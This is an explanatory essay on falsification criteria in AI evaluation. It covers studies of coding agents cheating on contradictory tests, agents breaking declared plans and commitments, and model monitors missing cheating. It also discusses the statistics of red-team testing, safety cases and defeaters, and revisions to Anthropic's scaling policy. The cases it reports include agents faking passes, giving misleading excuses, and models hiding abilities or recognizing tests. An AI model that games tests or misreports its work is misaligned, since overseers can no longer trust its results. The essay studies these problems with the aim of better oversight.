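Storing the criterion where the agent can't edit it is therefore necessary but not enough. In the migration, the checker could announce the 250-millisecond limit but keep secret which 1,000 queries it will use. The record should also let the agent report that it can't meet a criterion, because an agent whose only acceptable result is a pass has more reason to fake one.

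An AI model is a less reliable checker than a script. When Zhong and colleagues had Claude models look for cheating in agents' logs, the models caught 86 to 89 percent of it in small problems but only 42 to 65 percent in large projects. One model accepted an agent's excuse that it was preserving "backward compatibility", although the task was to replace the old behaviour.

These models are from 2025, and newer ones differ widely in how often they cheat. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that gave five models 20 small programming tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86 percent, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65 percent. The cheating was partly due to the instructions, which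 told the agent to follow the specification but also said that the task would be accepted when all tests passed.

When Ozer and Nti later added a short instruction to leave a contradictory test failing and report the conflict, none of seven models cheated in 280 attempts. This follow-up was exploratory, but the effect was clear. Telling some agents that a human auditor would review every change had a weaker effect, and in the registered analysis that effect could have been due to chance.

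General rules seem to be less effective than specific instructions. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and judges classified 57 percent of the solutions as cheating. A prompt that stated what made a solution valid lowered the rate by only about 6 percentage points. The instruction in Ozer and Nti's experiment may have worked better because it told the agent exactly what to do when the test and the task conflicted, though the two studies also used different tasks.

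Cheating can increase with one model upgrade and decrease with the next. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) looked at solutions that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks. The share that involved cheating rose from 2 percent for GPT-5.1 to 68 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 24 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73 percent for Claude Fable 5. It then dropped for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. A user who has checked one model's behaviour will need to check again after an upgrade.

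### What agents promise and what they do

Before the coding tasks, Ozer and Nti described dilemmas at work to the same models and asked what they would do. Each dilemma offered a shortcut, such as marking a failing test as skipped. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the shortcut in all 200, then cheated in 103 of 120 coding tasks. The two Claude models also rejected every shortcut but never cheated, so the answers didn't distinguish the models that would cheat from those that wouldn't.

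Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, explain why a model's answers to questionnaires may be a poor guide to how it acts as an agent. A written dilemma states the important facts and offers two or three choices, whereas a working agent has to notice those facts among emails, files and error messages, and can do almost anything a computer allows. An agent that says it would roll back a faulty migration may not recognize the fault when it happens.

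An explicit decision stated just before an action is more dependable. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) compared agents' stated decisions with what they did next. When software extracted the decisions from ordinary prose, 26 percent of one model's decisions and 22 percent of another's seemed to conflict with the action. These rates fell to 0.7 and 1.8 percent when the agents had to put the decision after a fixed label. Most of the apparent conflicts were therefore extraction errors, which is a good reason to write criteria in a format that a script can read.

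Agents can still break their promises under pressure. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), agents professed a strong commitment to their rules in every run, then broke them in 3 to 6 percent of runs, depending on the model. An operator who had only asked the agents about their commitment would have missed these violations.

Agents are much worse at following plans with many steps. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write plans and then carry them out with nothing forcing them to follow the plans. The agents completed the steps in the declared order in 12 to 45 percent of runs on three benchmarks, depending on the model and benchmark, and in 42 to 68 percent on a fourth. On the first three benchmarks, the rate was 11 percent or less for plans with more than ten steps.

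Some of these departures may have been sensible, as deviations from a research plan can be. But when Oota and colleagues used software that made the agents keep to the type of plan they had chosen, their success rate rose from 48 to 92 percent on simulated household tasks and from 36 to 44 percent on software tasks. The software also changed how the agents worked, for instance by letting some try several plans and pick the best, so following the plan may not explain all of the improvement.

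An agent can also make a promise it has no means of keeping. *Empty Commitments* (2026) discusses whether an agent will still be running when it needs to act. In the migration, an agent that promises to watch the error rate for 30 minutes may shut down as soon as it replies, so someone has to schedule the checker separately.

### The missing trial

No published controlled trial appears to compare agents that fix falsification criteria in advance with otherwise identical agents that don't. The closest experiment is in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents without predictions, with advisory predictions of an action's consequences, and with binding predictions that could block the action. The table gives a score out of 100 for following safety rules in digital tasks, and the percentage of household tasks that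 the agent completed and that the researchers could confirm as safe.

| Model | Digital: none | Digital: advisory | Digital: binding | Household: none | Household: advisory | Household: binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 |
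| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 |

Binding predictions improved rule-following for all four models in the digital tasks but helped only one in the household tasks. Advisory predictions made little consistent difference. Agents with binding predictions used about six times as much text per digital task as agents without predictions.

When Zhao and colleagues deliberately corrupted the predictions, some of the safety gains remained. The agents may have benefited from having to stop and reconsider, whatever the prediction was. Writing criteria in advance also makes an agent think about the task for longer, so a trial would need to separate the effect of the criteria from the effect of the extra thinking. One group of agents would commit to criteria before acting, and another would spend the same effort on planning without committing to anything. Researchers would judge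 both groups by the same hidden tests.

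## Safety claims in model reports and safety cases

An AI developer that tests a model for dangerous behaviour hopes to find none, and a small or clumsy test makes that result more likely. A weaker test therefore makes the model look safer. By contrast, a drug company usually hurts itself by running too small a trial, because the trial will probably miss the benefit the company hopes to find.

This reversal changes what a plan has to contain. P-hacking makes a nonexistent effect appear real, so a researcher's plan mainly has to limit the number of attempts. A developer can get the result it wants from a single, honestly reported attempt if the test is too weak to detect the danger. Its plan therefore also has to show that the test would probably detect the danger if it existed.

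### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 0.5 percent of one kind of request. A tester who sends 100 such requests has a 61 percent chance (0.995^100) of seeing no harmful answers. If customers later send a million such requests, the model will give about 5,000 harmful answers.

When n independent trials produce no failures, we can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This "rule of three" comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives the failure rate p at which n trials would have a 5 percent chance of producing no failures. For small p, the solution is close to 3/n. A hundred clean trials therefore put the limit at 3 percent, six times the true rate in the example. The tester would need 598 clean trials to lower the limit to 0.5 percent.

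*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applied this reasoning to eight public sets of prompts for red-teaming, which means trying to provoke a system into harmful behaviour. AdvBench, a well-known set, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight has 2,100. The table gives the chance that a model with a given rate of harm passes without a failure.

| True rate of harm | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
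|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A clean result on AdvBench is good evidence against a harm that occurs once in 100 requests, but almost no evidence against one that occurs once in 10,000. The top row supports Kaur's disagreement with critics who think safety benchmarks prove nothing. But the harms that worry people most, such as help with a biological weapon, may be rare enough to belong in the bottom rows.

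The number of trials needed depends on how serious a mistake would be. Kaur imagines a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts out considering safe and unsafe equally likely. This regulator should ask for a result that favours safety by 100 to 1. If an unsafe model does harm once in 100 requests and an acceptable one does harm half as often, that takes 915 trials without harm. If the unsafe model does harm once in 10,000 requests, and the acceptable one still half as often, it takes about 92,000.

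The number of trials needed depends on how much less harm an acceptable model is assumed to do than an unacceptable one. If an unacceptable model does harm in one of every 1,000 requests and an acceptable model does half as much, a clean result needs about 4,600 trials to favour safety by 10 to 1. If an acceptable model does only a tenth as much harm, about 2,560 trials are enough. A developer could pick the more convenient assumption after seeing how many trials it had run, so the plan should specify the assumption in advance.

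The number of prompts can also overstate the number of independent trials. Many test prompts are variations on a template, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. Kaur estimates that if prompts come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 between answers, 520 prompts are equivalent to about 274 independent ones. When an expert tries a hundred versions of an attack and adapts each to the last reply, the whole series counts as one trial.

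A safety report that counts prompts instead of answers can obscure how often a model gives harmful answers. For Claude 2, an old model, Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced at least one harmful answer. Kaur points out that readers can't work out from this what share of the answers were harmful, even though users receive answers.

Running more trials is often an inefficient way to strengthen a test. Suppose a team of attackers succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the result favours safety by 9 to 1. By Kaur's calculation, a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean trials to provide equally strong evidence about a harm that occurs once in 1,000 requests. If the team also succeeded against 85 percent of acceptable models, its failure would favour safety by only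 1.5 to 1. So even when attackers usually succeed against unsafe models, their failure is strong evidence of safety only if they succeed much less often against acceptable ones.

To estimate the 90 percent, a developer needs a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous ability. Running the test on this model is like planting a bug to see whether a software test catches it. According to Kaur, developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. The result can still mislead if the model being evaluated recognizes the test and holds back while the control doesn't.

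These calculations use rates of harm that Kaur assumed, so they show what a test could detect, not how dangerous any real model is. They also apply only to requests like those in the test, so a clean result implies nothing about customers' requests unless somebody shows that they are similar to the test's. Kaur recommends preregistering the kinds of harm, the lowest rate that the test should detect, the method for choosing prompts and the decision rule.

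### A standard that asks what would have changed the conclusion

Developers publish most of their safety tests in model reports, also called system cards or model cards, which they release with a model. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for how these reports should describe tests of chemical and biological abilities. They consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The standard assesses what a report discloses, so a developer could comply fully and still have run poor tests.

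Criterion 6(ii), on falsification, requires a report to state at minimum which test results or other evidence could have significantly changed its conclusion about the model's risk. For full credit, the report must also state whether the developer preregistered this, either publicly or with a credible third party. Taken literally, this asks only for a statement, so a report that truthfully says the developer did not preregister might also earn full credit. Preregistering with a third party is useful when a public criterion would reveal too much about how to make a weapon.

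McCaslin and colleagues wrote a sample passage for an imaginary company, which sent its conditions to the British and American government AI institutes before testing. The company would move its model into a higher risk category if at least three of these were true:

- The model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks.
- Novices who use it succeed at least 30 percentage points more often.
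- Attackers get past its safeguards at least 40 percent of the time.
- Internal tests find a "major" increase in threat in at least four scenarios.
- More than half of an expert panel thinks a safe release requires stronger safeguards.

This is far better than promising to act if the model seems dangerous, and it includes a rule for combining the results. The rule is open to criticism, because a model that raised novices' success by 70 points and beat the experts on every benchmark would meet only two conditions and could stay in the lower category. But the company sent the rule out before testing, so a biologist at either institute could have objected in time.

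### Three model reports from 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the standard. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed at the time. At least one report partly met 16 of the 23 criteria they counted, but none of the three gave concrete conditions that would have falsified its conclusion.

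The companies published these reports before the standard existed, so they hadn't broken any promise to follow it. All three researchers had helped write the standard. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment, so the companies could point out anything the assessments had missed.

Two of the companies partly met the criterion. OpenAI set "indicative thresholds" internally, and Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark. Reed and colleagues wanted Anthropic to explain how it would combine the results, because a reader who knows that a model passed three of seven thresholds can't tell whether passing a fourth would have changed the verdict.

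A test can hide an improvement, as an example from the Virology Capabilities Test shows. In this test, models solve problems in laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent, which suggests that o3 was no more capable. SecureBio, the organization behind the test, recommends a harder version in which the model has to identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent.

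| Version of the test | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one answer | 59% | 59% |
| Identify all correct answers | 35% | 44% |

SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's report, so there is no reason to suspect OpenAI of picking the easier version to hide o3's progress. Registering the test wouldn't have helped unless OpenAI had first checked that this version could separate two models already known to differ in skill. Without that check, OpenAI could have promised to issue a warning if o3 scored five points higher than o1, kept its promise, and still missed the difference between them.

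Gemini 2.5 Pro's report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. But the experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did, which biases that comparison in the model's favor. A developer that doesn't choose a comparison in advance can decide afterwards whether to present a score as a small improvement on the last model or as better than a virologist's.

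Reed and colleagues suggest that developers publish an "indicative" set of results that would signal a higher risk. They don't ask for binding thresholds, and they accept that a developer may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole. A developer could still change its mind, but it would have to do so in public.

### What the 2026 reports add

Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed. One detailed report is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards. The company gives thresholds set in advance for three tests of skills that would help somebody make a known biological weapon.

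| Test | Result that would be "notable" | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | At least 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that evades screening | All five criteria for all ten pathogens, by at least one method | All five criteria for one pathogen |

Anthropic concluded that the model may have crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a company has said it will add safeguards or stop. This threshold concerns helping people with basic technical training make known weapons. Anthropic had already decided to treat earlier models as having crossed it, so these scores were unlikely to change anything. The claim that the model is safe enough depends instead on its safeguards, and *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* warns that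 there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work.

A more demanding threshold concerns new weapons. A model crosses it if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 does not cross it, because the model has few original ideas, poor strategic judgment and poor calibration, and makes mistakes that only an expert would catch. These reasons are sensible, but the card's summary of the finding doesn't state what result would have reversed it.

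Anthropic could easily have based a falsification criterion on the expert ratings. Reviewers scored the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert), and none has yet given any model a 4. Anthropic could promise to treat the threshold as crossed if two reviewers gave a model a 4. It would also need a rule for disagreement, because two of the chemistry experts compared Mythos 5.1 to a knowledgeable specialist and a third gave it 0.

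The results of another exercise can be read in more than one way. Five biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic thinks the model largely closed the gap between generalists and specialists but left specialists a modest advantage. A critic could take the same scores as evidence that it can already substitute for a specialist. Five teams are too few to settle this, but a threshold set before grading would have prevented an argument about what the scores meant.

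In a manipulation test, a version of the model without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its risk thresholds. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated people. Both objections may be right, but the designers knew from the start that the people were simulated, which would have been an equally good reason to distrust a low score. A preregistered plan could have required a second test with human participants after any score in the range.

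OpenAI took a stricter approach to uncertain evidence when it assessed whether a model had reached the company's highest threshold for hacking ability. It said that, given the test results and experts' opinions, it could not rule this out. Under this approach, a developer gains no advantage from a weak test, because a test that can't rule out the danger doesn't count as a pass.

The clearest criterion in Anthropic's card concerns the AI research threshold. One of the company's two reasons for saying that the model hasn't crossed it is that the company has not seen AI cause a sustained doubling in the pace of its own progress. The company had applied the same test to the previous model, so it didn't invent the test for this one. A doubling would be hard to attribute to AI, and the company does the measuring itself, but readers know what observation would count against the claim.

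These reports are better in some respects, although Anthropic was already publishing thresholds for single benchmarks in 2025. The company has also moved away from treating thresholds as decisive. According to *Section 2*, a summary of its card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company relies less on strict rules for ruling a danger in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. That may lead to better judgments, but it makes criterion 6(ii) harder to meet.

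Developers also revise their tests. Claude Opus 5 led Claude Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 on Anthropic's virology questions, but trailed it by 0.55 to 0.59 after the company updated the software for them. Anthropic disclosed both sets of scores for these older models and doesn't consider the differences meaningful, which seems fair when the threshold is 0.221. OpenAI (2026) keeps a dated list of changes to its report on GPT-6 Astra, and noted on 22 September that it had updated some alignment tests and added the new results. Readers can see from such a list that a test changed after publication, but not what the company tried before publication.

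*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a reporting template in which developers would describe how they deal with the risk that unfavourable evaluations go unreported, and whether they tested earlier versions of the model without publishing the results. The template also mentions hashes of a private preregistration, which would let a company prove later that it hadn't altered a secret criterion. Like PREP-Eval, the template is voluntary.

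### Safety cases and defeaters

A model report presents many results and a verdict, often without a full account of how the results lead to the verdict. A safety case spells out the argument. Engineers divide the main claim into smaller claims, divide those again and support the smallest claims with evidence. The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, and makers of aircraft, trains and medical systems now use them.

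Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, studied a template for arguing that a model lacks the ability to cause serious harm by hacking. The template's main claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That claim depends on two smaller ones: that the model wouldn't give attackers meaningful help with conventional attacks, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

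When an argument requires every part to be true, small doubts about each part add up to greater doubt about the whole. Barrett and colleagues examined a safety case fragment with seven components and found that, if the components are independent, 95 percent confidence in the whole requires 99.3 percent confidence in each, since 0.993^7 is about 0.95. Under the same assumption, a developer who is 95 percent sure of each component should be only 70 percent sure of the whole. A developer can increase confidence in a claim by supporting it with several separate arguments.

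The requirement also increases the number of trials needed. After n trials without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. At 99.3 percent confidence, the limit is about 5/n, so a developer needs roughly two-thirds more trials to reach the same limit.

Some defeaters show that a claim in the argument is false, such as the $500 refund from an agent with a $50 limit. Others show only that the evidence for a claim is poor. For example, if the software that graded a model's answers in a safety test overlooks harmful ones, the model may still be safe, but the test doesn't show that it is.

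Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has much of this structure. Its argument about misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, consists of eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report also lists limitations that are defeaters, including that these capabilities might be stronger than the company believes and that models might recognize tests more often than it thinks. In the system card a few weeks later, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 had somewhat stronger covert capabilities than earlier models, but argued that this did not raise the risk. That argument would have been easier to check if Anthropic had stated in advance how strong these capabilities would have to become before the first claim failed.

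### The Nimrod inquiry and the charge of motivated reasoning

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod a few years earlier. In 2009, an inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave reported that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the design flaws that probably let fuel reach a very hot pipe.

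Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than thirty years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems left about 40 percent of the hazards it had identified marked "open", yet gave its customer, the Ministry of Defence, the impression that it had finished the work. The ministry's independent adviser, QinetiQ, approved the project without checking it properly.

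Writing a safety case is a good example of motivated reasoning, in which people look for arguments for a conclusion they already want to reach. The writer's job is to show that a system is safe, so they start with that conclusion and fill in the support. Participants in Norton, Vandello and Darley's hiring experiments reasoned in a similar way when they gave more weight to whatever qualifications their preferred candidate had.

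Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has raised a similar worry about AI. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make people's beliefs less accurate, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues, who come from the engineering tradition, defend safety cases but share part of the worry, warning of "paper safety", in which the document merely rubber-stamps a decision.

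They also object that many proposed safety cases for AI rest on the developer having tested the system before release and found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers test engines too, but they trust an engine mainly because they designed it to reduce known hazards and kept records throughout. A similar argument would be a good answer to the weakness of clean test results, if AI developers could give it. But developers understand why a model behaves as it does much less well than engineers understand why an engine works.

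In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that a coherent safety case used to be a sign that somebody understood the system, but an AI model can now write one that nobody understands. Companies also have little time to examine it before a release. They propose that whoever makes the decision should be able to explain, predict, challenge and revise the argument, but they haven't yet tried their tests of these abilities on real decision makers.

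This evidence doesn't show how often safety cases mislead. The Nimrod crash is one accident, and industries that use safety cases have also operated many dangerous systems without disaster. Neither the accident nor the good record proves much about the method without a comparison between similar systems that did and didn't have safety cases.

### Whether looking for defeaters is a real test

Defenders of safety cases can reply that a good one includes a serious attempt to refute it. In 2025, Barrett and colleagues recommended that developers bring in outside "safety-case red-teamers" whose explicit goal is to find flaws in the reasoning. This resembles the "friendly-hostile cooperation" that Popper relied on, and it gives the red-teamers a reason to want the claim to fail.

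The reply is persuasive if the search is good, but "we looked for defeaters and found none" is itself a claim of absence. Suppose the challengers would find a serious flaw half the time and never report a false one. They are then only twice as likely to find nothing when the safety case has no serious flaw as when it has one. If they would find a flaw 90 percent of the time, they are ten times as likely. A developer could estimate the challengers' detection rate by planting known errors in a copy of the safety case and counting how many they catch.

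The Nimrod inquiry shows a second weakness in the reply. Finding defeaters protects people only if failing to resolve one has a consequence, such as blocking approval. BAE Systems had identified possible problems with the plane, perhaps hundreds, and left at least dozens of them unresolved. It marked these "open", and the safety case was still approved.

The developer also usually decides whether a challenger's objection is serious. Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking defeaters by how much they would damage the argument, how likely they are to be right and how much effort they would take to resolve. This is a reasonable way to plan work, but a team near its release date may put off a defeater because it would take a lot of effort to resolve, or persuade itself that the defeater is unlikely to be right. Setting the rule for each defeater before the search begins makes both harder.

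### Turning a defeater into a criterion

Suppose a developer claims that its model can't break into a defended network, and a challenger objects that the testers gave the model poor tools. The developer can answer that the tools were good, and the two can argue indefinitely. To turn the objection into a falsification criterion, they have to agree on what evidence would prove the challenger right.

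They might agree that an outside firm gets two weeks to build better tools, and the model then makes twenty attempts on the same network. If two or more succeed, the claim has failed and the developer postpones the release. The firm judges the result, and the developer can't release the model until the firm has finished. Other objections need different criteria, as these invented examples show.

| Claim | Defeater | Criterion |
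|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers are harmful | The grading software overlooks harmful answers | Testers mix in 100 answers known to be harmful. If the software misses more than five, the result is inconclusive |
| The model isn't hiding its abilities | The method can't detect a model that hides them | Engineers train twenty copies to hold back. If the method misses more than one, nobody may cite a clean result |
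| The safeguards stop dangerous requests | Attackers will find a way round them | Outside attackers get 30 days. If one finds a method that works on most dangerous requests, the developer delays the release |

Failing the criterion in either of the first two rows removes a reason for thinking the model is safe, but doesn't prove that it is dangerous. The developer therefore has to repair the test and run it again. Without a rule that an inconclusive result blocks release, the developer could fail the check and release the model anyway on the grounds that nobody had found any harm.

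Some claims are hard to test this way, in some cases because the harm is too rare. Kaur calculates that even 100,000 clean trials can't favour half a given rate of harm over the full rate by 2 to 1 if the full rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000 requests. For harms this rare, Kaur thinks developers should admit that clean results can't establish safety and name the other evidence they rely on. Developers can also test earlier steps towards the harm. Attacks with biological weapons are rare and too harmful to wait for, but a trial can measure whether novices can complete one stage of the laboratory work with a model's help.

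Claims about unknown risks are even harder to test. Anthropic argues, for instance, that undetected severe misalignment is very unlikely and that its list of threats is sufficient. No single test before release can refute either claim, since the company has already looked where it knows to look. But a developer could commit to lowering its confidence in such claims if, within a year of release, outsiders find more than a stated number of serious behaviours that its assessment missed. Something similar happened in 2026, when Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests came to light.

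Other claims are hard to falsify because of their wording. A developer can defend a claim of "no unacceptable cyber risk" after almost any incident if it decides only then what is acceptable. Barrett and colleagues describe a choice between a sweeping claim that deserves little confidence and a narrower one that deserves more, such as a limit on the probability of damage above a stated sum. A single expensive attack wouldn't disprove the narrower claim, because unlikely events do happen, but everyone could see that it counted against the claim and roughly by how much.

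## What AI companies did when their published thresholds came near

Several AI companies have published policies that set out in advance what they must do if any model they build gets a bad test result. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 assessment from the research organisation GovAI, that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

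These policies started out as if-then commitments. If a model reaches a stated capability threshold, the company must have certain safeguards in place or hold the model back. In the announcement of its policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) gives the example of a model with enough biological skill to help someone make a dangerous weapon. The original policy then required the company to add stricter protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. A thief who copied the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, could run the model.

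An if-then commitment resembles a falsification criterion with a consequence attached. The company makes the commitment while the threshold is still distant, before it knows which product a delay would hurt. But Anthropic decides for itself whether a model has reached a threshold, and it can rewrite the policy, which it has done eight times. The table lists the first seven revisions. The eighth, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still in force on 2 December.

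| Version | Date | A main change | How Anthropic disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Six months between rounds of tests instead of three | Log entry that also admits four shortfalls |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New weapons threshold, and two AI research thresholds instead of one | Log entry, "minor updates" |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | More kinds of insider exempt from a security standard | Log entry, "minor revision" |
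| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | No more commitment to pause | Announcement with reasons |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | New wording for the AI research threshold | Log entry, "minor updates" |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can request outside reviews | Log entry |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Log entry |

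### Early promises

Anthropic called its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. In 2023 it described ASL-3 in detail. It also promised to define ASL-4 before it had a model that needed ASL-3; otherwise it would have been writing the rules for models it was already building.

The company only partly kept this promise. In March 2025 it named some abilities that would require more than ASL-3 and gave some detail on the safeguards. It activated ASL-3 two months later. But in February 2026 it still described the higher levels as "largely undefined", and Williams and Freund write that it never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards. The company's public log of updates has no entry about this.

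The log does cover smaller failures. In October 2024 Anthropic listed four ways in which it had fallen short of its first policy:

- It finished one round of tests three days late.
- It replaced the tasks it had specified for testing a model's autonomy without updating the policy.
- Some of its tests lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as having it reason step by step.
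- In one area, it had not designed the tests to establish the safety margin it had promised.

The third failure is probably the most serious, because it makes a model look safer than it is. Anthropic judged the extra risk minimal in every case. It responded to the late tests by allowing six months between rounds, openly explaining that a tight deadline had led to rushed, weaker testing. That reason is plausible, but the change also meant that the same delay would no longer break the policy.

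### A security standard that changed eight days before it applied

Anthropic's ASL-3 included a standard for protecting model weights from theft. At first, the only insiders the policy explicitly exempted were highly sophisticated ones controlled by a state. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, exempted all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. On 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and announced that it had activated ASL-3.

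The old wording arguably required Anthropic's defences to stop a skilled engineer who works with the weights every day from selling them to a rival company, but the new wording did not.

Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, accused Anthropic of quietly weakening a standard in its policy at the last minute so that it could meet its own requirements. "Quietly" is open to dispute, since Anthropic recorded the change in its log and published a marked-up copy of the policy. But in the log, Anthropic called the revision minor and didn't mention that the standard was about to apply for the first time.

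Stopping an engineer with daily access may well have been unrealistic in the time available. In that case, Anthropic could have kept the old wording and reported that it had not met it, as it had done with the late tests. An auditor who found a criterion changed this close to the result of a preregistered study would judge the study by the earlier version. The public record did at least allow Greenblatt to notice the change within days.

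### The end of the commitment to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe, unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 removed this language and split the old commitments into Anthropic's own plans and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic plans to carry out the first group, which includes keeping its ASL-3 protections, whatever its rivals do. Security strong enough to stop a state from stealing model weights is now only a recommendation.

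The first of Anthropic's three main reasons was that the thresholds turned out to be much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but those results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end.

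The other two reasons are that governments have acted slowly on AI safety and that one company may be unable to build some of the strongest safeguards. A report by the research organisation RAND describes its highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

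Williams and Freund also report the argument that Anthropic's old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a high threshold, because doing so could have forced it to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has set out this argument in more detail.

A promise to stop is empty if failing the test has no consequences, but severe consequences give the judge a motive to find that the model hasn't failed. In Boulding and colleagues' experiment on failing products, bringing in a new decision-maker was the most effective remedy. Anthropic instead mainly made the consequences less severe, though it also introduced outside reviews of some of its risk assessments.

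Anthropic also says, correctly, that it always planned the policy as a "living document", but its stated grounds for loosening the limits grew over time. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version allowed loosening them only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed loosening if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund think Anthropic let people believe that the commitment to pause was binding.

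Their first reaction to version 3.0 was rather negative, mainly because dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying it. They had already doubted that the company would pause, and they prefer honesty about this to a promise it would break. They still worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

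Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, warned in *TIME* magazine that without thresholds that a model either has or hasn't crossed, danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

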